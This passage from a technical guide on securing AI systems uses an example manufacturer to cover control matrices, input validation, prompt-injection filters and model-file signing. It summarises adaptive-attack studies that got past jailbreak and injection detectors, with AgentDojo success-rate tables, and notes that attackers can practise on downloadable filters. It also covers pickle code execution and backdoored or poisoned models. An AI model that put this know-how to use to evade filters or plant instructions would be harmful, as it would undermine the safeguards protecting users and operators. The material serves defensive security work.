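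Some of the missing guidance is in the outline under other control numbers. In its entry for SI-03(08), on detecting unauthorised commands, NIST advises checking incoming data for system-level commands, much as software already checks for SQL injection. Its entry for SC-07(10), on preventing exfiltration, covers information that leaks through ordinary use of a model. A team that searched the outline only for "input validation" and "output filtering" would miss both entries.

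SAFE-AI has a similar gap. In their row on sensitive information disclosure, Kressel and colleagues warn that a system may not adequately filter sensitive data from its responses, but they do not list SI-15 among the controls. A team should read each threat's description as well as the control numbers.

### Writing one record, with AC-06 as the example

NIST's draft entry for AC-06 is an example of a tailored control. The table shows it beside a record the manufacturer might write for the job that retrains the failure model.

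| Field | NIST's draft entry | The manufacturer's record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | AC-06, Least Privilege | The same |
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes | Yes |
| Life-cycle phase | Continuous | Training and maintenance |
| Assumptions | Access control for AI may be part of the organisation-wide identity system | The job's account comes from the company's identity system |
| Tailoring | Added discussion: minimum rights for users, services, models and pipelines, with service accounts limited to specific datasets, model files and computing resources | The job has its own account. It can read sensor history and repair records and save new versions for testing, but cannot replace the version in use |
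| Attacks | NISTAML.011 and NISTAML.013 | Somebody takes over the job and alters the training data or the model in use |
| Component and layer | No field | Training job, access layer |
| Owner | No field | Head of data engineering |
| Evidence | No field | Latest permissions list, and the log of a test in which the account tried and failed to replace the model in use |
| Residual risk | No field | A technician with a valid login can still file false repair records. The head of maintenance accepts this until the next annual review |

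NIST writes an overlay for many organisations, so it cannot fill in the last four fields for any one of them. But those fields hold much of what an auditor wants to see, and a company that copied NIST's format unchanged would have nowhere to record them. SAFE-AI has columns for the system element and the residual risk, but none for the owner or the evidence.

"Continuous" in NIST's entry means that the control applies throughout the model's life, though NIST expects the permissions themselves to change. RAND's table sorts controls into 15 families across four phases (design, development, deployment and operation), and 11 of the families, including access control and input validation, likewise appear in all four. RAND repeats them deliberately, because a company has to apply the same safeguard differently in each phase. For example, the manufacturer's training job needs the sensor history,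 while the prediction service needs only the latest readings.

The attack identifiers come from the 2025 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, and the entry lists them without names. The manufacturer should describe each attack in words, as in the table, and note the edition beside any identifier it copies. NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition on 9 November, with a separate index of attacks on agents, and is taking comments until 18 December. Once that edition is final, someone will have to check that the old identifiers still refer to the same attacks.

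For the evidence field, OWASP advises recording the data, threat model, model version, configuration and operating context with each test result, because the result depends on all of them. An entry that reads only "Passed, March" would be almost useless to the next assessor. The residual risk needs the name of someone with the authority to accept it, who will often not be the control's owner.

### Dividing responsibility with suppliers

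The owner field is harder to fill in when another company runs part of the system. The manufacturer obtains models in all three of the ways OWASP distinguishes, and the customer's share of the work grows from one to the next.

| Delivery model | Example | What the manufacturer has to secure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted by a supplier | The language model behind the assistant and the agent | The application, prompts, retrieved data, identities, tool permissions, output handling and monitoring |
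| Obtained elsewhere, run in-house | The email sorter | All of that, plus the choice of model, the integrity of its files, server hardening, isolation, patching and capacity |
| Trained or adapted in-house | The failure model | All of that, plus the training data, the pipeline, evaluation, the resulting model files and the decision to release |

If the manufacturer paid to fine-tune the hosted language model on its own repair reports, the division of responsibility would be somewhere between those in the first and third rows. The manufacturer would choose and protect the tuning data, while the supplier would run the training and store the tuned model.

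A control can also have two owners. Kressel and colleagues explain that the controls for an AI service are usually "hybrid", meaning the customer implements part of each and inherits the rest from the provider. They contrast these with common controls, which an organisation sets up once and shares across its systems. The customer and provider have to agree on who does which part of each hybrid control.

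AC-03 needs two entries for the hosted language model, one owned by the supplier and one by the manufacturer. The supplier has to keep its other customers and most of its own staff from seeing the manufacturer's prompts. The manufacturer has to decide which technicians may use the assistant, protect the key to the service and revoke it if it leaks. The manufacturer needs evidence for both entries.

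Renting computing power for an in-house model adds another party, the data centre operator. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, NIST's draft SP 800-239 describes security in shared AI data centres as the joint responsibility of the operator, the tenants and the model owners, but focuses mostly on the operator's duties. Tenants should therefore not assume that the operator's security measures protect their own accounts and model files.

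For controls that are the supplier's responsibility, OWASP advises turning each one into a requirement and checking the evidence. It suggests asking where the model runs, what the supplier logs, how long it keeps the data and whether it trains on customers' inputs. Some vendors offer a "private instance", but this may mean a private interface to a model that other customers share. Encrypting a prompt in transit doesn't stop the supplier from reading it, because the model needs the text in readable form. If a supplier won't explain how it handles a risk, the customer can accept the risk, add its own protection or go elsewhere.

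### Common mistakes and their signs

The most common shortcut is to give a whole product one label, such as a single matrix row called "purchasing agent, agentic". A team working from that row will look for prompt injection and excessive permissions, but will probably never test whether a supplier can fool the email sorter.

Some matrices list controls with no threat beside them, or only a phrase such as "general security". OWASP mentions protection against model inversion, an attack that reconstructs training data, in cases where that data isn't sensitive. Such controls can do harm as well as waste money. If the manufacturer added noise to its sensor history to hide individual readings, the failure model might miss more breakdowns without making anyone safer. If the team can't say which attack would become easier without a control, it should drop the control or find the missing threat.

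A control that the company wrongly believes it has inherited is more dangerous, because the matrix looks complete. The owner field names the supplier, but the evidence field is empty or links to a marketing page. Suppose the manufacturer has written "supplier" beside output filtering for the assistant. The supplier may well filter offensive language, but it cannot know that a torque value is wrong for a particular machine. The team should mark any control assigned to a supplier "open" until the entry cites a contract clause or a test.

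Finally, a matrix goes out of date when the system changes. OWASP warns that a change to a model, prompt, retrieval source, tool, policy or threshold can invalidate earlier evidence. For example, if a developer gives the assistant a tool for emailing answers to field technicians, the assistant gains a direct way to send out the contents of the supplier documents and confidential manuals it already reads. Developers can easily catch such a change by comparing the tools in the software's configuration with those in the matrix before every release, and holding the release if the lists differ.

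## Input validation: from checking ranges to reading untrusted text

Input validation works well in ordinary software because a programmer can specify what valid input looks like. If an order form has a quantity field, the program can accept whole numbers from 1 to 500 and reject everything else. This check doesn't rely on recognising attacks, so it also stops new ones.

The alternative is to list what is forbidden, which stops only inputs that are on the list or resemble something on it. The harder an AI system's inputs are to specify, the more its validation relies on this weaker approach. SI-10, the catalogue's entry for input validation, can therefore be a strong control for the failure model and a weak one for the purchasing agent.

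### Checks on sensor readings

The manufacturer can specify most of what the failure model should receive. A schema check confirms that every row has a machine number, a time and the expected readings in the right units. A range check rejects a motor temperature of 900 °C, since the motor would have melted before reaching it. A rate-of-change check rejects readings that show a bearing warming by 40 degrees in a second, because metal doesn't heat up that fast.

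The company also has to decide what happens after the system rejects input. If the system skipped bad rows, someone could hide a failing machine by sending nonsense, because the machine would get no score. It would be safer to open an inspection whenever valid readings stop arriving. The enhancement SI-10(03) covers how a system handles invalid input, and NIST also lists SI-17, on fail-safe procedures, as a candidate for its overlay.

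Outlier detection compares whole rows with past data, so it can catch strong vibration from a machine whose motor draws no current. In the training data, it can pick out a technician who reports "no fault found" far more often than colleagues do. But real breakdowns are also rare, so a program that deleted every unusual record would delete the examples most needed for training. A person should review the outliers before removing them.

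In its outline, NIST recommends automated monitoring for poisoning and evasion under SI-04(02) and for activity outside known parameters under SC-05(03). It gives no thresholds or methods for either, so the manufacturer has to work out the limits from its own sensor history.

Evasion can pass every one of these checks. Suppose healthy machines vibrate at 2 to 6 millimetres per second, a worn bearing produces 9, and the range check accepts anything up to 50. If an attacker makes the sensor report 5.5 instead of 9, the value has the right format, falls within the range and resembles many past readings, so nothing in the number shows that it is false. The company would do better to check the source, as SI-10(05) suggests, or to add a second sensor so that an attacker has to falsify both consistently.

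Some predictive systems also read untrusted text. NIST's second use case for predictive AI is a system that scans job applicants' résumés, and the manufacturer's system sorts emails, both of which anybody can write. The kind of input a system takes therefore matters more for SI-10 than the kind of output it produces.

### Detectors of adversarial examples

A subtler form of evasion changes an input so slightly that a person would still classify it correctly but the model would not. Researchers call the result an adversarial example, and much of the early work used images. After several failed attempts to make models classify adversarial images correctly, some groups tried to detect and reject them instead.

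Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers and defeated all of them. They considered attackers who didn't know about the detector, those who knew its design, and those who knew everything about it. Against attackers with full knowledge, five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple image datasets.

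One of the ten used a second neural network to separate altered images from originals. On handwritten digits, it caught 98% of altered images when the attacker did not try to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then searched for changes that fooled both the classifier and the detector. They succeeded every time, with only about 10% more distortion than was needed to fool an undefended classifier. On small colour photographs, which the designers had not claimed to handle, this method and a similar one had to flag 40% of unaltered images to catch 70% of altered ones, even when the attacker was unaware of the detectors.

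Such an attack is called adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after a defence has been fully specified, using knowledge of that defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

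Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen recent defences against adversarial examples from three leading conferences, including some detectors, and circumvented every one. Designers had often tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack to their own. The researchers thought some versions of the underlying techniques may improve robustness, but they wanted stronger tests before anyone claimed so.

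The same pattern later appeared with language models. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) examines detectors of jailbreaks, prompts that users write to get around a model's safety rules. Adaptive attacks pushed detection close to zero, and harmless prompts that looked malicious caused more false alarms.

It is less clear how far this applies to the failure model. An attacker who can alter a few sensors can change fewer values than one who can alter every pixel of an image, and physics links the sensor readings to each other. A detector might well work better on these readings than on photographs. The manufacturer should still test it against an attacker who knows how it works before relying on it.

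### Why text is harder to validate

Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent. Before the technicians' assistant answers, software joins the system prompt, the question and the retrieved passages into one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The model computes its answer from the whole sequence. Markers can show where a supplier's document begins, but they are tokens too, and nothing forces the model to treat the text after them as information rather than instructions.

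*Securing Generative AI Systems* (2026) concludes that many risks of generative AI come from how the systems are built and cannot be configured away, which limits what perimeter controls can do. Training a model to resist attacks can make it less likely to follow the wrong text, but does not give it separate channels for instructions and data.

Some familiar checks remain useful. The assistant can reject questions longer than a few hundred words, which keeps costs down and blocks attacks that need long inputs. The document import job can accept only certain file types and remove invisible text, so that the model reads the same words as a person who opens the file.

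Companies judge the text itself with a classifier, usually a much smaller model, that scores how likely each text is to contain an injection. The software drops texts that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also drops more harmless text. A company can screen users' prompts, retrieved documents or both.

Repair manuals are hard to filter because they consist largely of instructions. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a combined set of defences wrongly flagged 5.7% of legitimate retrievals. Most of these contained instruction-like language, such as descriptions of system commands in technical documentation. A filter that removed such passages from a repair manual would remove the instructions technicians want to read.

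An easier method is to mark the untrusted text and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. This relies on the model to comply, whereas run-time labels on data let other software block an action.

### The 2025 study of adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences used special prompts, training against known attacks, separate filters, or a secret the attacker doesn't know. Most of the papers that introduced them had reported attack success rates near zero.

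The researchers chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work against each of the twelve defences. Some attacks used gradients, which measure how a change in the input affects the output. Others trained an attacking model by trial and error, or had a language model repeatedly rewrite its best attempts. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Attack success rates exceeded 90% against most of the defences.

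The filter tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a simulated office where an agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. The automated attack was allowed up to 800 attempts per scenario and had access to each filter's score and decision. The table compares this attack with AgentDojo's standard fixed attack. The last column gives the share of users' tasks that Gemini-2.5 Pro completed with the defence switched on.

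| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI filter | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Spotlighting (marks text) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
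| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |

PIGuard appeared to block the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 71% of scenarios. Many successful injections read like ordinary office procedures, so a filter could hardly flag them without also flagging real procedures.

The choice of model also made a large difference. GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack completely even without a defence, and Spotlighting cut the adaptive attack's success from 75% to 47%. This is better than one would expect from Nasr and colleagues' remark that prompt-based defences add no robustness. They believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't show it. Small differences between rows mean little because results varied a lot between runs, and the Protect AI figures leave out some scenarios.

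Human participants and the automated search both attacked 29 of the scenarios. The participants together broke all of them, and the search broke 69%. The contest's other figures are less informative. For five of six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with Prompt Guard than without it, probably because of who submitted what and how often. Beginners and people who resubmit the same text can distort an average.

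The study assumed a strong attacker. A dishonest supplier emailing the purchasing agent wouldn't see the filter's score and might attract attention by sending hundreds of strange emails. But three of the four filters are small models that anyone can download, so the supplier could practise on a private copy first.

### Follow-up studies and newer filters

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., November 2026) is a follow-up from Google DeepMind, with several of the same researchers. The team notes that human attackers in a well-known public contest had almost stopped finding attacks that worked on recent Gemini models. It therefore built a stronger automated attacker, with 16 cooperating agents and up to 320 attempts per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon, the best of the seven models tested, resisted the attacker in 66 of 100 scenarios, and the others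 in 1 to 10.

These tests ran the Gemini models without external filters, so they measure the models alone. One smaller test with the filters on used an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios as the 2025 study. An attacker with only 25 attempts per scenario succeeded in six of the 80.

This apparent progress should not be credited to the filters alone. The main tests gave the attacker many more attempts and used harmless goals, such as an unrelated entry in a health log, which a model has less reason to refuse. The 2025 attack had up to 800 attempts. Nobody has yet published a test of the same current model against the same attacker with and without the filters. Kurakin and colleagues themselves recommend several layers of defence.

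Developers have also released filters built for agents. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors, old and new. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for AgentDojo and for τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk, without a language model. The tool results were therefore harmless by construction, so any flag was a false alarm. Liu then planted known attacks and used BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and code with hidden instructions.

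The first two columns below show false alarms on AgentDojo at the detectors' normal settings. The other columns show how many attacks each detector caught after Liu adjusted it to flag 1% of harmless text.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmless tasks stopped | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protect AI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
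| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

This helps explain PIGuard's good results in 2025. It blocks a large share of all inputs, including harmless ones such as a message confirming a password change. When false alarms are kept to a tolerable rate, it misses nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark.

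Liu traces much of the variation to training data. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which accounts for its 95% result. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. Inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52% of the cases whose attack text was in its training data and 56% of the others. Training helps a detector when the text has the same form as the text it will screen. Horizon-Labs' developers trained their detector on documents and tool results with planted instructions, and it performed best on both agent benchmarks.

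So the newer filters are better, and a team that tried a filter in 2024 has reason to look again. But Liu used only fixed attacks, and so calls the detection rates upper bounds. It is still unknown whether Horizon-Labs or Wolf Defender would withstand the kind of attack that broke the older filters.

### Validation at every step of an agent's task

A chatbot's designer can list the places where text enters, but an agent takes in new text after almost every action, so checking only the user's request would miss most of what could mislead it. The table lists the purchasing agent's inputs, plus two it would gain if it could open links or deal with suppliers' own agents.

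| Input | What a program can check | What it can't check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result of a stock query | The part number exists and the quantity is a whole number | Whether a plausible figure is true |
| Supplier's price list | Known columns, and prices near the last ones | Free text in a "remarks" column |
| Supplier's email | Sender, size and file types | What the text tells the agent to do |
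| Description of a tool | It matches the version the company approved | Whether the approved wording was misleading |
| Saved note | Fixed fields, with date and task | Instructions copied from an old email |
| Web page | The address is on an approved list | Text that other people can add to the page |
| Message from another agent | Sender's identity and fixed fields | Free text that repeats an attacker's words |

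Ordinary validation is still very useful for untrusted text. Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they look like part of the software, but the model reads them as text, and a supplier can change them overnight. The company can reject any description that differs from the approved one. It can also delete the "remarks" column if the agent doesn't need it. Each time the team replaces a free-text field with a number or a choice from a list, a classifier has one less field to judge.

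Where free text has to stay, checking it at every step makes a false alarm more likely. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of inputs and its errors are independent, a task with 20 inputs has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. In Liu's figures, Protect AI's filter flagged 30% of harmless outputs but would have stopped 69% of harmless tasks, although these had only three or four outputs on average.

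Long documents cause a similar problem because many filters split a text into overlapping windows and flag it if any window scores too high. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. At a 1% false-alarm rate per window, a harmless document of that length has a 98% chance of being flagged. To keep the rate for the whole document at 1%, the filter must raise no more than about one false alarm in 40,000 windows. A team that tests a filter on short emails should expect it to flag a larger share of harmless machine manuals.

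Labelling each input by type is a simple way to reduce a filter's false alarms. Sheltron, one of the detectors Liu tested, accepts such labels. It flagged 86% of harmless τ-bench outputs when they were labelled "other", but 4% when they were labelled "tool result". Liu didn't test tool descriptions or messages between agents, so a company should test those itself.

### Ten malicious documents in a million

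Attacks are rare in real traffic, so even a good filter's alarms are hard to act on. Suppose a service receives one million documents a day, 10 of them malicious, and its filter catches 90% of the malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each day the filter would flag 9 malicious documents and about 10,000 harmless ones.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- Missed attacks: 10 − 9 = 1
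- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. Perfect detection would add one true alarm and leave the 10,000 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 9 in a million.

Published tests show the same collapse. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), 89% of one detector's alarms were correct when a tenth of all texts were attacks, but only 7% were correct when one text in a thousand was an attack. A benchmark in which half the texts are attacks is therefore a poor guide to the alarms a security team will see on an ordinary day.

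If the service in the example blocked every flagged document, it would discard 10,000 harmless ones to stop nine malicious ones. Blocking automatically makes sense only where losing a document hardly matters, or where a narrow rule, such as an exact match with a known attack, is almost never wrong. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests on a mixture of attack collections. At a 1% false-alarm rate, its detectors caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks, and none was good enough to block text automatically.

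Quarantine holds a document until someone reviews it. At two minutes each, 10,000 alarms a day would take more than 330 hours to review, or the work of over 40 full-time reviewers. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent receives 2,000 emails a day, a 1% false-alarm rate holds back only 20, which one person can read in 40 minutes. The bigger danger in that case is boredom. If a real attack arrives once a month, the reviewer will release about 400 harmless emails for each malicious one, and may well release the malicious one by habit.

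Logging avoids interrupting work but doesn't block anything. It is most useful after an incident, when the team wants to know what else the same supplier has sent. A sensible middle course for the purchasing agent is to let it read a flagged email but require a person to approve any order that follows. A false alarm then causes a short delay instead of a lost email.

### Keeping filters without relying on them

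The main reason to keep filters is that a company can add one without changing the model or the agent, and the smaller ones are cheap to run. Nasr and colleagues bypassed every filter they tried but still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. Many real attackers probably copy a known attack text and move on if it fails. Filters also alert the company to attempted attacks that it would otherwise discover much later or not at all.

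Filters delay a determined attacker only a little. With Gemini-2.5 Pro, the typical successful attack in 2025 took 13 attempts without a defence and 21 to 46 with a filter. The example above assumed that the filter catches 90% of attacks. If an attacker had practised on a copy of the filter and it caught only 10%, the service would get one true alarm a day and the same 10,000 false ones.

People disagree about whether adding more filters would help. Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that their attacks still worked against several filters combined. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that signals of different kinds, such as where a text came from or whether two models disagree about it, are harder to fool together than one stronger filter. They can both be right, because small classifiers trained on similar attacks are likely to make similar mistakes, so a second one adds little, while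 an attacker can't change an email's origin just by rewording it. Combining different kinds of signals still needs a test as hard as the one Nasr and colleagues ran.

Stronger evidence favours checks that don't depend on a model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups that guarded secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and only an output check written in ordinary code prevented every leak. Some companies combine input and output classifiers.

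For the assistant and the agent, the manufacturer should record the filter under SI-10 as a way to detect attacks and stop the simple ones. The evidence field should give the false-alarm rate on the manufacturer's own manuals and emails, the detection rate at the same setting, and whether the test attacks were fixed or adaptive. Under residual risk, the manufacturer should state that a well-written injection will get through and name the control that limits the damage.

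## Protecting the model itself

At the model layer, a company has to keep the model's file secret and unaltered, and also make the model behave correctly when someone attacks it through its inputs. Both are necessary because a failure-prediction model with a secure file can still give a low score to a falsified reading, and making the model robust to such attacks doesn't help if someone replaces its file.

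The manufacturer itself stores the files for the failure model, which it trained, and the email sorter, which it downloaded. It has reason to keep the failure model secret, because an attacker with a copy can practise attacks on it. The sorter is public, so secrecy would achieve nothing, but an altered copy could misfile invoices or run malicious code. The language models behind the assistant and the purchasing agent are in a supplier's data centre, so the manufacturer has to rely on the supplier's evidence that they are protected.

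### Guarding the weights

*Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3* (Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) recommends encrypting model files at rest, which protects the weights on a stolen disk or a misplaced backup. But a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls the running server may be able to copy them from memory.

NIST's draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), describes two hardware controls that help protect a model. Confidential computing processes data in a protected area of the hardware that neither the operating system nor the data centre's operator can read. A hardware root of trust is a fixed component that checks software before it runs, including the low-level software that starts the machine. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* also includes protected areas, along with a cheaper measure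 that companies easily forget, which is to track and destroy retired hardware because an old disk may still hold weights.

The company has to restrict who can write to the model file to keep it unaltered. In the manufacturer's matrix, only the release process can install a new version of the failure model. Guo and Tomlinson would also have a person approve each release, partly because staff can deploy the wrong version by accident. They count AI agents as potential insiders too. If the manufacturer let a coding agent maintain the training job, the agent's account should not be able to approve releases.

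Limits on outgoing traffic can slow down a thief who gets past the other controls. Guo and Tomlinson mention rate-limited gateways for some high-security data centres but give no figures. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Copying it out at one megabyte per second would take about 39 hours, and the limit would hardly affect ordinary text answers. The failure model might be only 20 megabytes, which would take 20 seconds to copy at the same rate. For a small model, the company should block all outgoing connections from the server except those that deliver scores.

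The draft gives basic recommendations, and Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centres still lack established security standards. NIST's January outline lists the controls for protecting stored information (SC-28), isolating processes (SC-39) and checking integrity (SI-07), but doesn't tailor them. The manufacturer also has to add its own limit on bulk copying to SC-07(10), which deals mainly with leaks through ordinary use.

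### Model files that can run code

Some model files can run code when a program loads them. The best-known such format is pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can import and call functions. Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF hold only data in a fixed layout, so a loader has no instructions to carry out.

Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, in the year to June 2026, and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%). Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 21 files "unsafe" and almost 3,000 "caution". According to *PickleBall* (2025), publishers also tend to leave the old pickle file in place after converting a model to Safetensors, so a program may load the wrong one.

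Restricted loaders run only functions on an approved list, and scanners inspect the file before loading. Both make mistakes. Qin and colleagues report that one restricted loader rejected 51 of 252 harmless models, and that PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706. Three existing scanners couldn't process any of the files in which an attacker had packaged the pickle data unusually. Qin and colleagues' own scanner caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and flagged only 0.7% of the harmless ones. But they built the benchmark themselves and included a type of attack they had designed the scanner to catch.

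The simpler option is for the manufacturer to avoid the pickle format by downloading the Safetensors version of the email sorter and deleting any pickle copy. If the publisher offers only pickle, the team can convert the file once on an isolated machine with no network connection or passwords, then wipe the machine. The team also has to check the repository for separate program files, since a safe weight format doesn't stop those from running.

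### Signing a model, from build to loading

A digital signature lets a server check that a model is the one the company released. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for such signatures. For the failure model, the process could work like this:

1. The training job puts the weights, the list of input variables, the scaling values and the settings into one folder.
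2. After the tests and the approval, the release process computes a hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes.
3. The release process lists all the files with their hashes and signs the list with a private key. It saves the signature separately, so the model's files stay as they were.
4. Before loading the model, the prediction server computes the hashes again and compares them with the list. It also checks the signature with the matching public key.
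5. The server confirms that the signer is the one it expects. If any check fails, it refuses the new version, keeps the old one running and alerts the model's owner.

The fifth step is easy to leave out, but anybody can sign a model with their own key, so the server has to check that the signature comes from the expected signer. IBM, for instance, tells customers which email identity to expect when they verify one of its Granite models. The training job should not have access to the private key, because an attacker who took over the job could then use it to sign an altered model.

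The specification also allows "keyless" signing, which ties a signature to a login rather than to a key the company has to store. A company with its own certificate system can keep using it to sign models.

Many companies skip the check at loading time. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that publishers such as NVIDIA sign their models, but verification on the servers that download them is still manual. On Kubernetes, a widely used system for running server software, an add-on can check the signature before the model's program starts. A signature file only shows that somebody signed the model, so for the evidence field, the manufacturer should change one byte in a test copy and record that the server refuses to load it.

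### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed these exact files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model works well. If the failure model was trained on false repair records and learned to overlook a fault, the company would still sign the poisoned model and every server would accept it. Google (2025) calls signing a first step towards trusting a model, because nobody can find tampering by reading the weights.

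| Problem | Would the check reveal it? | What else helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone edits the weights after signing | Yes | Restricted write access |
| Someone substitutes a model signed with another key | Yes, if the server expects a particular signer | A fixed list of signers |
| Someone poisoned the training data | No | Records of data origin, and tests of behaviour |
| Someone edits a prompt template that nobody signed | No | Signing the whole folder |
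| Someone reinstalls an old signed version with a known flaw | No | A list of permitted versions |
| Someone alters the weights in memory after loading | No | Hardware protection and repeated checks |

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that relies on unsigned templates, which many projects treat as ordinary text that anyone may edit. Signing and checking the whole release prevents that attack. NVIDIA already signs the weights, configuration and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) as one unit, but *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that the signature doesn't cover the machine-learning library or the graphics driver. Attackers can also corrupt a model in a graphics processor's memory, and Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which this made the model much less accurate.

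A further gap arises when people run a compressed, or quantised, copy of a language model. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which produces a new file with new hashes, so the original developer's signature doesn't apply to it. Often a third party made the copy and can sign it, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains that the third party could just as validly sign a version with a hidden backdoor.

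Liu and Tsai checked whether outsiders could recreate compressed GGUF model files and compare them with the published versions. They examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories, and none recorded enough about the build to allow this. In a trial on four repositories, they supplied two missing details and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on a common type of processor. In principle, then, outsiders could often reproduce the files if publishers recorded how they made them. A company that needs a compressed model can avoid the problem by verifying the signed original, compressing it in-house and signing the result.

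Even an exact reproduction shows only that the model was compressed as claimed. If the original contained a backdoor, the copy would too. Abugharbia and colleagues warn that further training may fail to remove a backdoor, and they advise companies to attack every imported model themselves before using it. The manufacturer could start by testing the email sorter on invoices that contain unusual phrases or formatting. A clean result would lower the risk, but testers can easily miss a backdoor that responds only to one secret phrase.

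### Hardening the failure model

Evasion is still possible when the model file is intact. Adversarial training is the standard way to make a predictive model more resistant to evasion. For each training example, the program searches for a small change to the input that increases the model's error as much as possible, then trains the model to give the correct answer on the changed input. The developer limits the size of the changes in advance, and the model gets no particular protection against larger ones.

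Adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018) reports results on small colour photographs. The method raised the model's accuracy under a strong attack from under 4% to about 46%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered photographs from about 95% to 87%. Training also takes longer because the program has to search for an attack at every step.

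Randomised smoothing provides a mathematical guarantee, which adversarial training alone doesn't. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and runs the model on all of them. The most frequent answer becomes the system's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to the input smaller than a certain radius R can alter that answer:

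R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

- σ is the standard deviation of the added noise.
- p_A is the probability of the most frequent answer under noise, and p_B that of the runner-up.
- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.10) is about −1.28.

Suppose the failure model outputs either "open a work order" or "do nothing". The team scales every reading so that one unit equals its usual standard deviation, then adds noise with σ = 0.5. If the model outputs "open a work order" for 90% of the noisy readings, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64 units.

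If one unit of vibration is 1.5 millimetres per second, an attacker who alters only the vibration sensor would have to change its reading by at least 0.96 mm/s to have any chance of suppressing the work order. The radius covers all sensors together, so if an attacker changed four of them equally, the guarantee would hold only up to half as many units on each. Because the team estimates p_A from a limited number of noisy copies, it should use a cautious lower estimate, which gives a slightly smaller radius.

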